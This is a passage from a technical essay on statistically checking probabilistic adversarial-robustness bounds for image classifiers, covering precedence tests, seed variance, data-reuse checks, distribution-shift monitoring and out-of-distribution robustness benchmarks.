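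The spread of radii also depends on what the image shows. In experiments with MNIST classifiers, Bosman, Münz and colleagues found significant differences between digits in most cases. A random fifth of the training set has nearly the same mix of digits as the rest, so these differences should not cause many violations on the official test split. However, one fragile digit can set the bound for all ten. For future work, Blohm and colleagues propose using the predicted class alongside confidence, which would give each digit its own curve.

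### Why the thesis has no hypothesis test

Blohm deliberately does not calculate how surprising each flagged run would be if the guarantee held. A run has up to about 10,000 confidence levels, each with its own estimated violation rate. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest tends to be too high and may exceed the limit even when no true rate does. He thinks one could calculate the probability of such a false alarm but argues that the answer would not mean much. Any test would have its own error probability on top of ε and δ, and it would need a very large number of experiments.

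He prefers to inspect the results. If the worst rate and the count are both well below their limits, he concludes that the guarantee holds on new images. If not, he looks for the reason.

This works well for clear cases, such as the 65 runs in the later study without a violation, but less well for borderline ones, where two or three images decide whether a run passes. In those cases, an evaluator can spend a long time explaining a difference between splits that doesn't exist. Other researchers are more willing to use formal tests. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, base a measure of robustness on hypothesis testing, though they use it to assess networks before deployment rather than to check a bound on a test split.

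Blohm's objection is strongest for the rate check, where the many levels complicate the calculation. The count check produces one number per run, and the theorem directly gives its limit. The eight flagged ResNet20 runs failed on that number alone. For a fixed curve and independent test images, the number of violations follows a binomial distribution, so calculating how often eight would occur by chance takes one line.

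## Testing whether a violation is larger than chance allows

With PGD as the oracle, whether a run passes can depend on just two images. Blohm and colleagues state bounds up to a confidence level, κ_max, that about 1.3% of their validation draws exceed, so roughly 130 of the 10,000 test images should exceed it too. The number varies a lot between networks. In the thesis's 56 PGD runs, which used the same p_min of 0.01, it ranged from 76 to 436, according to Blohm's figures.

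### How much two violations can show

The feed-forward network with TRADES had a worst violation rate of 1.65%, which is consistent with two violations among 121 images. For two violations among 120, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.2% to 5.9%, so the true rate could be well below or well above the 1% limit. If the true rate were exactly 1%, 34% of samples of 120 images would have two or more violations. The smallest count that fewer than 5% of such samples would reach is four, a violation rate of 3.3%.

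The worst violation rate for VGG11 with TRADES was 1.70%. No group with fewer than three violations gives that figure after rounding, so there were at least three. Three violations among 176 images would give 1.70%, with a confidence interval from about 0.35% to 4.9%, which doesn't exclude the limit either.

More images would help, but an evaluator needs roughly 800 at the given confidence level to have an 80% chance of detecting that a true rate is 2% rather than 1%. If only 1% of images reach that level, the test split must contain about 80,000.

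### The worst of thousands of confidence levels

These probabilities apply to a confidence level chosen in advance. But the rate check searches all levels for the worst one, so false alarms are more common.

Suppose that 0.5% of the most confident 2% of images are fragile, meaning that their radii lie below the bound, and that no other images are. Then one image in 10,000 is fragile, which is the most the guarantee allows. Suppose also that the bound is the same throughout this range and that 100 test images reach κ_max. An evaluator who checks only κ_max has a 9% chance of finding a rate above 1%, which requires at least two of those 100 images to be fragile. If she also checks the lower levels, the chance rises to 26%, because two fragile images among the 199 most confident are then enough (2/199 is slightly more than 1%).

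So the search nearly triples the false alarms in this example, rather than multiplying them by thousands, because the groups at neighbouring levels contain almost the same images.

Blohm says he did not use a hypothesis test because of the large number of confidence levels, but most of these levels are redundant. The bound is constant along each step of the curve, so raising the confidence level within a step can only remove images from the corner of confident and fragile images. The corner at the low-confidence end of a step therefore contains all the others in that step. An evaluator needs to test only one corner per step, or at most |M| corners in total, and the longest published curve has 60 steps.

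With PGD, each corner has a probability below 0.0001 under the guarantee, so on average fewer than one of 10,000 test images should fall in it. The chance that six or more fall in a given corner is at most 0.06%. The chance of a false alarm anywhere on the curve is then at most 3.6% (60 × 0.06%), however much the corners overlap, so six fragile images in any one corner would be good evidence against the guarantee. The feed-forward runs with TRADES had at most four violations on the curve, so they would need at least two more fragile images above κ_max to reach six.

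The two-dimensional version of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound, which Blohm uses in his thesis, also covers every corner at once. But with 10,000 test images, its margin at 95% confidence is about 2.5 percentage points, or 250 times ε.

A permutation test can check the worst violation rate directly. The evaluator measures each clean validation image once, using the same oracle as for the test images, and computes the curve and the worst violation rate. Then she pools the two sets and, 999 times, splits the images at random into sets of the original sizes and recomputes both. If the images come from the same distribution, the original rate is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 rates, so it has at most a 5% chance of being among the 50 highest. The test accounts for her search for the worst level because she repeats that search in every reshuffle.

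The reshuffling requires no further oracle runs. At the published speed, PGD would need about three minutes for the 10,000 clean validation images on the slowest network, VGG11 with TRADES. The test has its own error probability, as Blohm says any test would, but the evaluator chooses it, just as she chooses δ. The test works on a single network, so it does not require many experiments.

This test checks whether clean validation and test images have the same distribution of confidences and radii. The published check tests something different. This test can't use the noisy copies, because they differ from clean test images even when nothing is wrong with the split.

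### An exact test for a sample minimum

For a single confidence level, the evaluator doesn't need to reshuffle. Suppose she has s validation images and m test images, all independent and from the same distribution, and takes the smallest validation radius as her bound. She can then directly calculate the probability that at least k test images have radii below that bound.

She can line up all s + m images from smallest to largest radius. At least k test images fall below the validation minimum exactly when the first k places all belong to test images. Every ordering is equally likely, so the first place belongs to a test image with probability m/(s + m). Given that, the second does with probability (m − 1)/(s + m − 1), and so on. The answer is

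m(m − 1)…(m − k + 1) ÷ [(s + m)(s + m − 1)…(s + m − k + 1)].

The formula doesn't depend on how the radii are distributed, or on whether the network is robust. (The proof of the sample-size formula contains the same ratio with s = m, for the hypothetical second sample.)

The test's result for the published runs depends on the value of s. If all 989,534 draws count as separate images, each factor is about 0.01, so a violation has a probability of 1%, and two or more have a probability of 0.01%. If only the 10,000 distinct CIFAR-10 images count, each factor is about one half. Two or more violations then have a probability of 25%, and the probability falls below 5% only for five or more. With the 12,000 distinct MNIST digits, each factor is about 0.45.

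Statisticians call this a precedence test when they count values below a threshold, and an exceedance test when they count values above it. Holcombe (2025), in *The Building Blocks of Classical Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing Procedures*, traces the idea to Gumbel and von Schelling, who in 1950 counted how many values in one sample exceed a chosen value from another. Engineers have used such tests to compare product lifetimes because they can stop the experiment after the first few failures.

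A minimum is an unreliable threshold because it depends on a single image. *Sidak-type tests for the two-sample problem based on precedence and exceedance statistics* (2016) notes that outliers can make tests based on extreme values perform worse, and sets its thresholds a few places in from the ends of each sample. This would be sensible here too, because one badly scanned digit with a radius near zero would make the validation minimum so low that hardly any test image could fall below it, and the test would miss a real difference. With 10,000 images in each set, an evaluator could instead use the fifth-smallest validation radius and check whether twelve or more test images fall below it, which would happen by chance with a probability of 3.8%.

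### Extending the test to the whole curve

The lower-bound curve is a series of minima, so a test for the curve has to combine them. Holcombe describes a way to do this using statistically equivalent blocks. The s validation values divide a line into s + 1 intervals, and a new value from the same distribution is equally likely to fall in any of them. The same is true in two or more dimensions if the evaluator divides the space one block at a time, with each cut passing through one validation point.

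The region below the curve can be cut into blocks in this way. The first block contains every possible image whose radius is smaller than those of all the validation images. The validation image with the smallest radius sets the edge of this block. Suppose its confidence is 0.35. The second block contains the images with confidences above 0.35 whose radii are too large for the first block but smaller than those of all the validation images with confidences above 0.35. Each further block starts from the confidence of the validation image that set the previous block's edge. Fraser (1951), in *Sequentially Determined Statistically Equivalent Blocks*, showed that the rule for the next cut may depend on the blocks already cut.

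For j blocks, the probability that exactly w of the m test images fall inside them is

C(w + j − 1, w) × C(m − w + s − j, m − w) ÷ C(m + s, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When s and m are equal and large, this is very nearly a coin-tossing problem. The number of violations behaves like the number of tails before the j-th head.

The table applies this to 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images.

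| Steps of the curve | Expected violations | Violations needed for a probability below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 |

The result is exact if the evaluator fixes the number of steps in advance. Holcombe warns that choosing the blocks after seeing the data can invalidate the distribution. The published curves followed a fixed rule, but the number of steps they had before reaching κ_max depended on the data, so the formula is an approximation for them. The formula also assumes that no two radii are equal. Ties are common because PGD moves in fixed steps, and a test image that ties with the bound does not violate it. The published count also leaves out images above κ_max. Ties and omitted images both reduce the number of violations, so the formula will tend to overstate how likely chance is to produce a high count.

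The total number of violations also doesn't show how they are spread over the steps. Nine violations under the same step would be suspicious, even though nine spread over 26 steps would be unremarkable. The probability of nine under one given step is 1 in 512, so the probability of this happening under any of the 26 steps is at most about 5%. Holcombe describes a version of the precedence test that uses the largest number in any one block. *A class of Šidák-type tests based on maximal precedence and exceedance statistic* (2022) combines such counts from both ends of the sample and derives their exact distribution. Blohm and colleagues don't say how the violations were spread over the steps, so applying the version Holcombe describes to their results would require rerunning the code.

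### Reassessing the published counts

The next table shows probabilities that are not in the paper, calculated with the curve formula for every published setting that had a violation. Each is the chance that a single run's count would equal or exceed the highest published count. The calculation uses the longest curve published for that setting, which makes chance the most plausible explanation. For auto_LiRPA, "every draw" means 31,635 images and "distinct images" means about 11,140, because the draws miss some of the digits.

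| Network, training and oracle | Most violations | Longest curve | Probability if every draw is a separate image | Probability if only distinct images count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, standard, PGD | 2 | 46 | 8% | over 99% |
| Feed-forward, TRADES, PGD | 4 | 22 | 0.01% | over 99% |
| ResNet20, standard, PGD | 8 | 3 | 4 × 10^−15 | 5.5% |
| ResNet20, TRADES, PGD | 4 | 42 | 0.1% | over 99% |
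| VGG11, TRADES, PGD | 9 | 60 | 3 × 10^−8 | over 99% |
| Feed-forward, TRADES, auto_LiRPA | 7 | 9 | 5% | 62% |
| ConvBig, TRADES, auto_LiRPA | 44 | 4 | 4 × 10^−24 | 1 × 10^−11 |

Eight violations for ResNet20 would be nearly impossible if the million draws provided as much information as a million separate images. If they provided only as much as 10,000 images, the probability of eight or more violations in one run would be 5.5%. But eight was the highest count in 25 runs on five networks. If the five networks gave independent results, the probability that at least one would have eight or more violations would be about 25%.

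The number of failed runs is also consistent with chance. With 10,000 distinct images and three steps, chance alone produces four or more violations 34% of the time, and 8 of the study's 25 runs (32%) failed. So there may be no shift to explain for ResNet20 with standard training. The same calculation doesn't fit VGG11 with standard training, whose curves had four or five steps and no violations in any run. With 10,000 clean images, a four-step curve has no violations only one time in 16, yet this happened for all five networks.

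ConvBig's 44 violations, by contrast, are far too many for a curve with three or four steps, however the images are counted. Chance would be a reasonable explanation only if the curve had more than 30 steps. The run still passes the count check once the limit is corrected to 75 or 100, because the guarantee for auto_LiRPA is so loose that a bound can satisfy it even when the validation draws and the test images plainly differ. An evaluator who wants to know whether her sampling worked, not just whether the guarantee held, should investigate further.

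The table is limited because Blohm and colleagues report the highest count and the range of curve lengths for each setting, and these may come from different runs. This doesn't matter for ResNet20 with standard training, where every curve had three steps, and it hardly matters for ConvBig. It could matter for VGG11 with TRADES because, if every draw counted, nine violations would be even less likely on a curve with 26 steps than on one with 60.

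The thesis avoids this problem because its appendix lists the steps and violations for each run. The curves from the 56 PGD runs had 2,374 steps in total, and the test images produced 111 violations. The formula would predict about 35 violations if all 670,313 draws in each run counted as separate images, and about 2,570 if only the 8,000 or 9,600 distinct images counted.

The actual number is three times the first figure and less than a twentieth of the second. So the noisy copies usually lower the curve well below what clean images would give, but not as far as the same number of new images would. These totals are only a rough guide because the runs share test images. The "over 99%" entries in the table mean that chance could easily produce that many violations with clean images. But the real counts are much lower than clean images would produce, so 10,000 clean images are a poor model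 of those curves too. An exact test is possible only for a curve drawn from clean validation images.

### Testing the number of failed runs

Blohm and colleagues excluded two settings, which left 5 failures in 180 runs, and compared this rate with δ, which was 1%. If each run failed independently with a probability of 1%, the chance of five or more failures would be about 4%. Correcting the auto_LiRPA limit leaves three failures, and the chance of three or more would be 27%. The full study had 17 failures in 230 runs, and the chance of 17 or more would be below one in a billion.

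These figures are unreliable because repeated runs on one network aren't independent. The 180 runs come from only 40 pairs of a network and an oracle. Suppose the three VGG11 failures came from one network and the two ConvBig failures from another. If each pair counts as a single trial with a 1% chance of failure, the probability of at least two failures in 40 is about 6%. Only one failure remains after the correction, and the probability of at least one is 33%. If the five failures came from five different networks instead, the evidence would be much stronger.

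Even the 40 pairs aren't independent, because they share test images. The calculation also assumes that Blohm and colleagues chose the 180 runs beforehand, but they left out the two settings after seeing the failures.

A better design would use a new random split of the images for each network and count each network once. Doing this with PGD on a few hundred small MNIST networks would take little compute.

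### Why δ does not predict the share of failed runs

The permitted failure probability δ concerns only the validation sample, whereas a run fails because of what the test images show.

A valid bound can easily fail the count check because the limit is an expected value, and a run whose expected count is close to the limit will often exceed it. Suppose just under 0.03% of all images lie below a three-step curve, as the guarantee allows with PGD. The expected number of violations is then just under three, but four or more occur about 35% of the time. The share of failed runs in a study could therefore be far above δ even if every bound were valid. If 0.06% of images lie below the curve instead, the guarantee is false, but the run still passes 15% of the time, with three or fewer violations.

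The probability of an invalid bound could also be far below δ, because the proof is very conservative. With 989,534 independent images, the chance of missing a particular corner that has probability 0.0001 is about 1 in 10^43. The proof's figure is half a percent because it must cover trillions of possible corners and uses loose approximations. Under the theorem's assumptions, an invalid bound would almost never occur.

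Failed runs would be rare too if the draws were really a million independent images. At κ_max, two fragile test images are usually enough to fail the rate check, and the formula for a minimum gives this a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Even three failures in 180 runs would therefore be surprising. The share of failures came out near 1% by coincidence, so it is not evidence that the sampling met the theorem's assumptions.

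Blohm suggests that future work combine ε and δ into one statement for a fixed sample size s. Statistically equivalent blocks provide such a statement. As Holcombe explains, the probability that a new observation falls in any j of the blocks follows a Beta(j, s + 1 − j) distribution. This distribution gives the probability of any range of failure rates.

To use it, an evaluator could decide in advance to keep only the first ten steps of her curve, starting from the lowest confidence, and to hold the bound constant after that. With 10,000 clean, independent validation images, the share of new images below the curve would average 0.1%, and she could be 99% confident that it was below 0.19%. The ε-net theorem gives 7.2% for the same steps and images. However, her bound would stop rising after the tenth step, so it may be needlessly low for the most confident predictions.

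## Finding the cause of a violation

When there are more violations than chance would explain, the cause could be the validation images, the added noise, the attack, the test images or the trained network. Five of the six flagged runs of the feed-forward network with TRADES and PGD are in one validation split, and Blohm and colleagues suggest that a distribution shift may be the reason. The clustering needs an explanation, because if the 25 runs divide evenly into five splits and the six flagged runs are distributed among them at random, the probability that all five runs of some split are flagged is 100 in 177,100, or about 0.0006.

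### Five failures that may be one event

That calculation treats the runs as independent, but the runs on one split share the same validation digits and trained network. The figure of 0.0006 therefore shows that something the five runs share made them fail together, but it doesn't show whether the cause was the split or the network.

Chance also remains a possible cause. The worst violation rate in this setting may come from just two test digits. New draws from the same validation digits tend to give a similar bound, so the same two test digits can make all five runs fail. Suppose the million draws contain no more information than 12,000 clean digits. At a fixed confidence level, one network then has a 21% chance of at least two test digits falling below the bound, and at least one of five independent networks has a 69% chance. If every draw counted as a new digit, the 69% would fall to 0.05%.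 The true probability is somewhere between 0.05% and 69%, and the published results don't narrow that range much.

### A design that separates the causes

The easiest check is to list which test digits violate the bound in each run. If the same two digits appear every time, the five runs show the same failure, and the evaluator can look at those digits to see whether they are badly written or badly scanned.

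To tell whether the split or the network caused the violation, she has to vary one while keeping the other fixed. If A is the suspicious fifth of the MNIST training set and B to E are the other four fifths, she can train ten networks with different random seeds on D and E, then compute a bound for each network from each of A, B and C. This gives 30 bounds, all checked on the same test digits.

If the bound from A fails for most networks while those from B and C hold, the cause is the digits in A. If all three bounds fail for just one network, the cause is that network. If nearly all 30 bounds fail, the cause must be something they share, such as the noise, the attack or the test digits. A few scattered failures are probably due to chance.

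These networks train on only 24,000 digits, half as many as the published networks, so they may behave differently. The evaluator should also train ten new networks on B to E, as Blohm and colleagues did, and compute their bounds from A. If most of them fail, the original failure was not caused by one unusual training run. But this alone doesn't show whether the digits in A are unusual or the digits in B to E produce unusual networks, so she also needs the other 30 bounds. At the published speed of 0.3 minutes per run, PGD would take about 12 minutes to compute all 40 bounds.

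The table lists these checks along with others that test the noise, the test images and the attack.

| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Draw new noisy copies for the same network | Failures come and go | An unlucky set of draws |
| Retrain with new seeds on the same training digits | Only the original network fails | That training run |
| Use A, B and C with the same networks | Only A fails, for most networks | The digits in A |
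| Rebuild the curve from clean digits | The number of violations is ordinary for a clean curve | The noise |
| Pool clean validation and test digits and reshuffle | The original violation rate is among the highest | A real difference between the two sets |
| Measure both sets with a second oracle | The violations disappear | The attack |

The five runs on the suspicious split already serve as the check with new noisy copies, and all five failed. The noise could still be the cause, because its strength was the same in every run.

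Removing the noise can move the curve up or down, so comparing the violation counts with and without noise is not enough. With 12,000 validation digits and 10,000 test digits, a curve from clean digits should have about 0.83 violations per step by chance. If the clean curve's count is consistent with chance, and the noisy curve lies above it where the original violations occurred, the noise has raised the bound. The evaluator can confirm this by halving and doubling the noise, which should change the number of violations.

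If the reshuffling test finds a difference between A and the test digits, she can repeat it to compare A with B and C, using the networks trained on D and E. A should match B and C because each is a random fifth of the training set. If it does, but all three differ from the test digits, the difference in writers between the training and test sets would be an obvious possible cause.

A researcher should check how far the violating digits fall below the bound before running a second oracle. On MNIST, the published attack moves in steps of 0.5/256, or about 0.002, so a violation of that size could disappear with a finer step. If the violation remains, auto_LiRPA could measure robustness on the 22,000 clean digits in both sets in about six minutes per network. The two methods have to be compared at the same confidence levels, but the published auto_LiRPA and PGD bounds cover different ones.

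Randomness in a good attack seems to have little effect on averages over many images. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack, the standard group of attacks for their leaderboard, on four networks with four random seeds each, and robust accuracy barely changed. A bound that depends on one or two images could be more sensitive to the seed.

### How much training runs differ

The best evidence that a training run can matter comes from *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, by Le and Cao. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, changing only the random seed, and stopped training each one when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They tried to certify the first 100 test digits with α,β-CROWN, a leading verification tool, allowing five minutes per digit.

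At a perturbation limit of 0.007, the tool certified 54.3% of the digits on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. The certified share differed by 83 points between the best and worst networks, although the standard deviation of the networks' accuracy was only 0.057 points. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on improving certified robustness. None reported confidence intervals, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points.

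The variation is less extreme in terms of radius. The average certified share falls from 81.6% at a limit of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so most radii lie close together. A difference between networks of about 0.001 in the typical radius, or a seventh of the limit, would be enough to produce a spread this large. Some of the variation may also come from how hard each network is to verify, because a digit that the tool cannot settle in five minutes counts as uncertified.

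A fragile network has small radii on its validation images too, so fragility alone does not make it violate its own bound. It violates the bound only if it is less robust on the test images than on the validation images. Le and Cao compared the number of certified images among the first 50 with the number among the other 50, and on MNIST the correlation across networks was between 96.6% and 98.9%. A network that was unusually robust on one half was almost always unusually robust on the other. This makes a mismatch between validation and test digits less likely, at least for typical digits.

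On a second dataset, photographs of the Martian surface with and without frost, the correlation ranged from 31.1% to 83.4% depending on the perturbation limit. Le and Cao conclude that a seed that does well on validation images may not do well on new ones. The warning is reasonable, but with only ten networks, a correlation of 31% has a 95% confidence interval from about −40% to 79%.

These networks were trained normally, whereas the flagged feed-forward networks were trained adversarially, which seems to give much more consistent results. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports an average accuracy under PGD of 22.31%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, for five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) reports 43.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points,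 for four runs on CIFAR-10.

*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) finds similar stability for classifiers that take a vote over noisy copies of each image. Over five seeds, the standard deviation of the average certified radius was below 0.5% of the average on MNIST and at most about 4% on CIFAR-10. All three papers measure averages over many images, so two of their networks with similar averages could still have very different smallest radii.

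### Separating the network from the test set

Differences between networks on one test set can exaggerate their differences on new images. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, Jordan (2023) trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet with identical settings. Their accuracy on the official validation images had a standard deviation of 0.118 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation of their accuracy on the underlying distribution was only 0.034 points. Over 90% of the variance in validation accuracy therefore came from using a finite set of images.

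The estimate relies on how errors combine. Suppose each network's mistakes on different images are independent. One network will still make fewer mistakes than another on a given test set, just as one person gets more heads than another in 100 coin tosses, but its luck will not carry over to new images. Only variance beyond this amount reflects a real difference between networks. For n test images, Jordan estimates the variance on the distribution as

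n/(n − 1) × [variance of the test error − (1/n²) × sum of the variances for single images].

An image that 36% of networks classify correctly, for example, contributes 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.23 to the sum.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 support this account. Jordan trained 60,000 networks for 64 passes through the data and split the test set in half. The quarter of networks that were most accurate on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. Networks trained for only four passes did differ in quality, and their accuracy on the underlying distribution had a standard deviation of 0.52 points.

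For ordinary accuracy, then, a seed that scores well is mostly lucky with the particular test images. But when the MNIST networks were ranked by certified robustness, the ranking on one half of the images nearly matched the ranking on the other. Le and Cao's MNIST figures therefore support their doubt that Jordan's result extends to certified robustness.

Jordan's formula works for any per-image score, so an evaluator could score each violation as 1 and every other image as 0. The evaluator would train many networks on the same digits, compute each one's bound from the same validation split, and estimate how much the true violation rate varies between networks. Some variation is normal because each bound is a minimum and may be slightly too high or too low. Violations are so rare that the evaluator would probably need hundreds of networks, which is practical only if the networks are small.

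She would not need to vary the starting weights, the order of the images and the random changes to them separately. Jordan found that in long training runs, varying any one of these produced as much variation as varying all three. Even multiplying a single weight by 1.001 near the start of training had about the same effect. After 128 passes, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, while networks with entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19%.

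Distribution shift also makes networks differ more in accuracy. The same 1,000 ImageNet networks had an estimated standard deviation of 0.257 points on the distribution behind ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, compared with 0.034 on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Jordan does not know why shift has this effect. If accuracy varies widely between retrained networks on the test images but not on the validation images, that is a reason to suspect a shift.

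### Testing for data reuse

If a developer chooses a seed or a stopping point because the network looks robust on the validation images, those images will tend to have larger radii than new ones. The bound will then be too high, and test images will violate it. Choosing by the test images tends to hide violations instead. An evaluator who sees too many violations should therefore look for decisions that involved the validation split. However, a choice of settings common to all five MNIST splits would not explain why only the suspicious one failed in every run.

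Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, test whether a classifier depends on a particular set of images, without using new ones. They estimate its error rate on that set in two ways. The usual estimate is the share of images it misclassifies. For the other, they shift each correctly classified image by up to five pixels to make the classifier fail, and leave the misclassified images unchanged.

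Moving images onto misclassified neighbours creates many extra errors, so each misclassified image gets a weight of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of neighbouring images the procedure would move onto it. The weighted error rate then has the same expected value as the usual error rate if the classifier is independent of the images. If developers have tuned the classifier to the images, the usual error rate will be too low, but the weighted one should be less affected because it includes shifted images. A large gap between the two is therefore evidence that the classifier depends on the images.

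The test detected dependence on the 1.27 million ImageNet training images with 99.9994% confidence, as it should. It found none on the ImageNet test images, with a p-value of 0.96 for a VGG16 network and 1 for 120 ResNet50 networks combined. This is weak evidence that reuse did no harm, because the test also failed to detect dependence on a set of training images the same size as the test set. Werpachowski and colleagues acknowledge that the test may lack power.

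Retraining the network with new seeds and averaging over them helps to identify how developers reused the test images. The advantage disappears if they picked a seed that happened to do well on those images, but remains if they tuned the network's design or training settings to them.

The test assumes that a slightly shifted image is as likely to occur as the original. That is plausible for ImageNet photographs, but Werpachowski and colleagues exclude MNIST and CIFAR-10 because their images are centred. The test also concerns wrong labels rather than robustness radii. For the published robustness bounds, a simpler check would be to reserve some validation images, use them for no decisions, and see whether their smallest radii are lower than those of the other validation images.

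### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of images could plausibly come from the same distribution. One common method is to train a second classifier to tell the sets apart and check whether it does better than guessing on images it has not seen. The kernel two-sample test instead compares the average similarity of images within each set with the average similarity between the sets. In both cases, reshuffling the images between the sets shows how large a difference chance would produce.

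An evaluator can apply such a test to pixels, to a network's internal features, or to confidence and radius.

A pixel test is the most general, but it can detect differences that have nothing to do with robustness. It will always separate the noisy validation copies from clean test images, so only a comparison of clean images is informative. Even that comparison may detect a difference between the writers of the MNIST training and test digits. All five splits would share this difference, so it couldn't explain why one split failed every time.

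Features are the numbers that a network computes on the way to its scores. A test on them ignores details that the network discards, and it may show what kind of image is over-represented in one set. However, matching features do not guarantee matching robustness. Two images with the same values in the last layer before the scores receive the same confidence, but their radii can differ because a small change in the pixels may alter those values much more for one image than for the other.

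Testing confidence and radius is the most relevant option, because the bound depends on nothing else. However, a general test is most sensitive to differences among typical images. Suppose ten of 10,000 test images have radii below those of all 10,000 validation images. The two distributions of radii then differ by only 0.1 percentage points at the low end. Random samples of this size routinely differ by a whole point somewhere, so a general test would probably find nothing. The exact test for a minimum would detect the problem easily, because the probability of ten such images is only 0.1% if both sets come from the same distribution.

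Testing every split also increases the chance of a false alarm. If an evaluator tests five sound splits at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, she has about a 23% chance of flagging at least one as unusual. If she suspects a split because its runs failed, testing the same radii on the same test images doesn't give her new evidence.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

A real difference between the validation and test images may be harmless. The model could even be more robust on the test images, in which case a two-sample test would detect the difference although the bound still held. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example for accuracy, in which the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. Any reasonable test would detect this shift, but a classifier that separates the classes well remains accurate.

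They therefore test whether performance has worsened by more than a chosen tolerance. They calculate an upper limit on the old error rate from labelled images of the original kind. They keep updating a lower limit on the new error rate as new labelled images arrive, and raise an alarm when it exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, however often they check. Ordinary confidence intervals don't have this guarantee, and in the simulations their false alarms accumulated as the checks continued.

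One experiment used a small network trained on clean MNIST digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. The new digits had visible distortions such as blur, a zigzag line or a slight displacement. Only the displacement was consistently harmful, though it is arguably the mildest of the three to a person. Another experiment, on CIFAR-10, used a method that gives a set of possible labels and allowed coverage to fall by 5 points. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently reduced coverage by more than that.

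These distortions could still weaken a robustness bound. A zigzag line could leave most labels correct while moving many digits much closer to a label change. A tolerance of 10 points is also far too loose for a guarantee that allows 1% of confident images to violate it.

An evaluator can adapt the method by counting each violation as an error. She has to run the oracle on each new image, but she doesn't need true labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow the new error rate to be compared with a fixed limit instead of the old error rate, so she can use the guarantee as the limit. For a three-step curve with PGD, that limit is 0.03% of images. She also needs a confidence bound suited to rare events, because with 10,000 images the basic Hoeffding bound has a margin of about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is 40 times the limit.

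The number of images she needs depends mostly on how far the shift raises the violation rate above the limit. If the true rate were ten times the limit, she would need about 1,000 images for a single binomial test with a 5% false-alarm rate to have an 80% chance of detecting the excess. If the rate were only twice the limit, she would need about 30,000. Continuous checking would require somewhat more in both cases.

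When the source of the images can change over time, the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long harmless period can delay the alarm. If a carmaker has seen no violations in 10,000 images and a new camera then raises the rate to ten times the limit, even the true average will not cross the limit for another 1,100 images. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents a method for detecting a change at an unknown time, and the method's expected delay is shorter when the average loss increases more.

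Labels are often expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the number required in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They use a second model to label a large set of images, then correct its average error using a small set with true labels. The limit on false alarms holds however inaccurate the second model is. They point out that methods without any true labels need assumptions about the deployed model's calibration that are difficult to validate.

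For robustness, a fast attack could serve as the second model, and a slow verification tool could supply the correction on a few images. This might work well for average robustness, but it would help much less with violations that occur at a rate of one in several thousand, because a small corrected sample would usually contain none.

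## Robustness measured on images from other sources

Monitoring detects a harmful shift only after the classifier is in use. An evaluator can get an earlier warning by measuring robustness on images collected or processed differently from the training images. The largest study of this kind is *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It covers 706 classifiers, nearly all trained to resist attacks, and 23 dataset shifts, which change the source or appearance of the images but not the classes.

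### How much robust accuracy falls

Fifteen of the shifts are artificial corruptions, such as fog, blur and noise, each at five strengths. The other eight are natural, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. They include new photographs collected by the original procedure, artistic renditions, and objects photographed against random backgrounds.

Each classifier needed 80 evaluations, too many for AutoAttack, so Li and colleagues used MM5, which is about 32 times as fast. On the original test images, robust accuracy under the two attacks differed by 0.16 percentage points on average. They also compared the attacks on shifted images for ten of the classifiers, and the results there never differed by more than 0.4 points. Using the faster attack should therefore not distort the comparison between original and shifted images.

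Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, 20 points on CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean limit of 0.5, and 27 points on ImageNet with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. (The averages in the paper's introduction are 18, 31 and 24 because they also include attacks unlike those used in training.) Some shifts reduced robust accuracy by much more than average. On CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity limit, it fell by 38 points for artistic renditions, 32 for changes in contrast and 30 for fog.

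These falls combine changes in ordinary accuracy with changes in robustness, because robust accuracy counts every mislabelled image as a failure. Dividing robust accuracy by ordinary accuracy gives the share of correctly labelled images that withstand the attack. The last two columns of the table show this share for the most robust model in each setting.

| Setting | Ordinary accuracy, original → shifted | Robust accuracy, original → shifted | Robust share of correct images, original | Robust share of correct images, shifted |
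|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 93.2% → 76.0% | 70.7% → 44.4% | 76% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 95.5% → 80.0% | 85.0% → 60.8% | 89% | 76% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 78.9% → 45.8% | 59.8% → 23.6% | 76% | 51% |

For the first model, robust accuracy fell by 26 points. It would have fallen by only 13 if the robust share of correctly labelled images had stayed at 76%, so about half of the loss comes from extra wrong labels. Wrong labels alone don't affect the lower-bound curve, which ignores true labels. The other half comes from a larger share of the correctly labelled images having a label change within the limit, and this could affect the curve.

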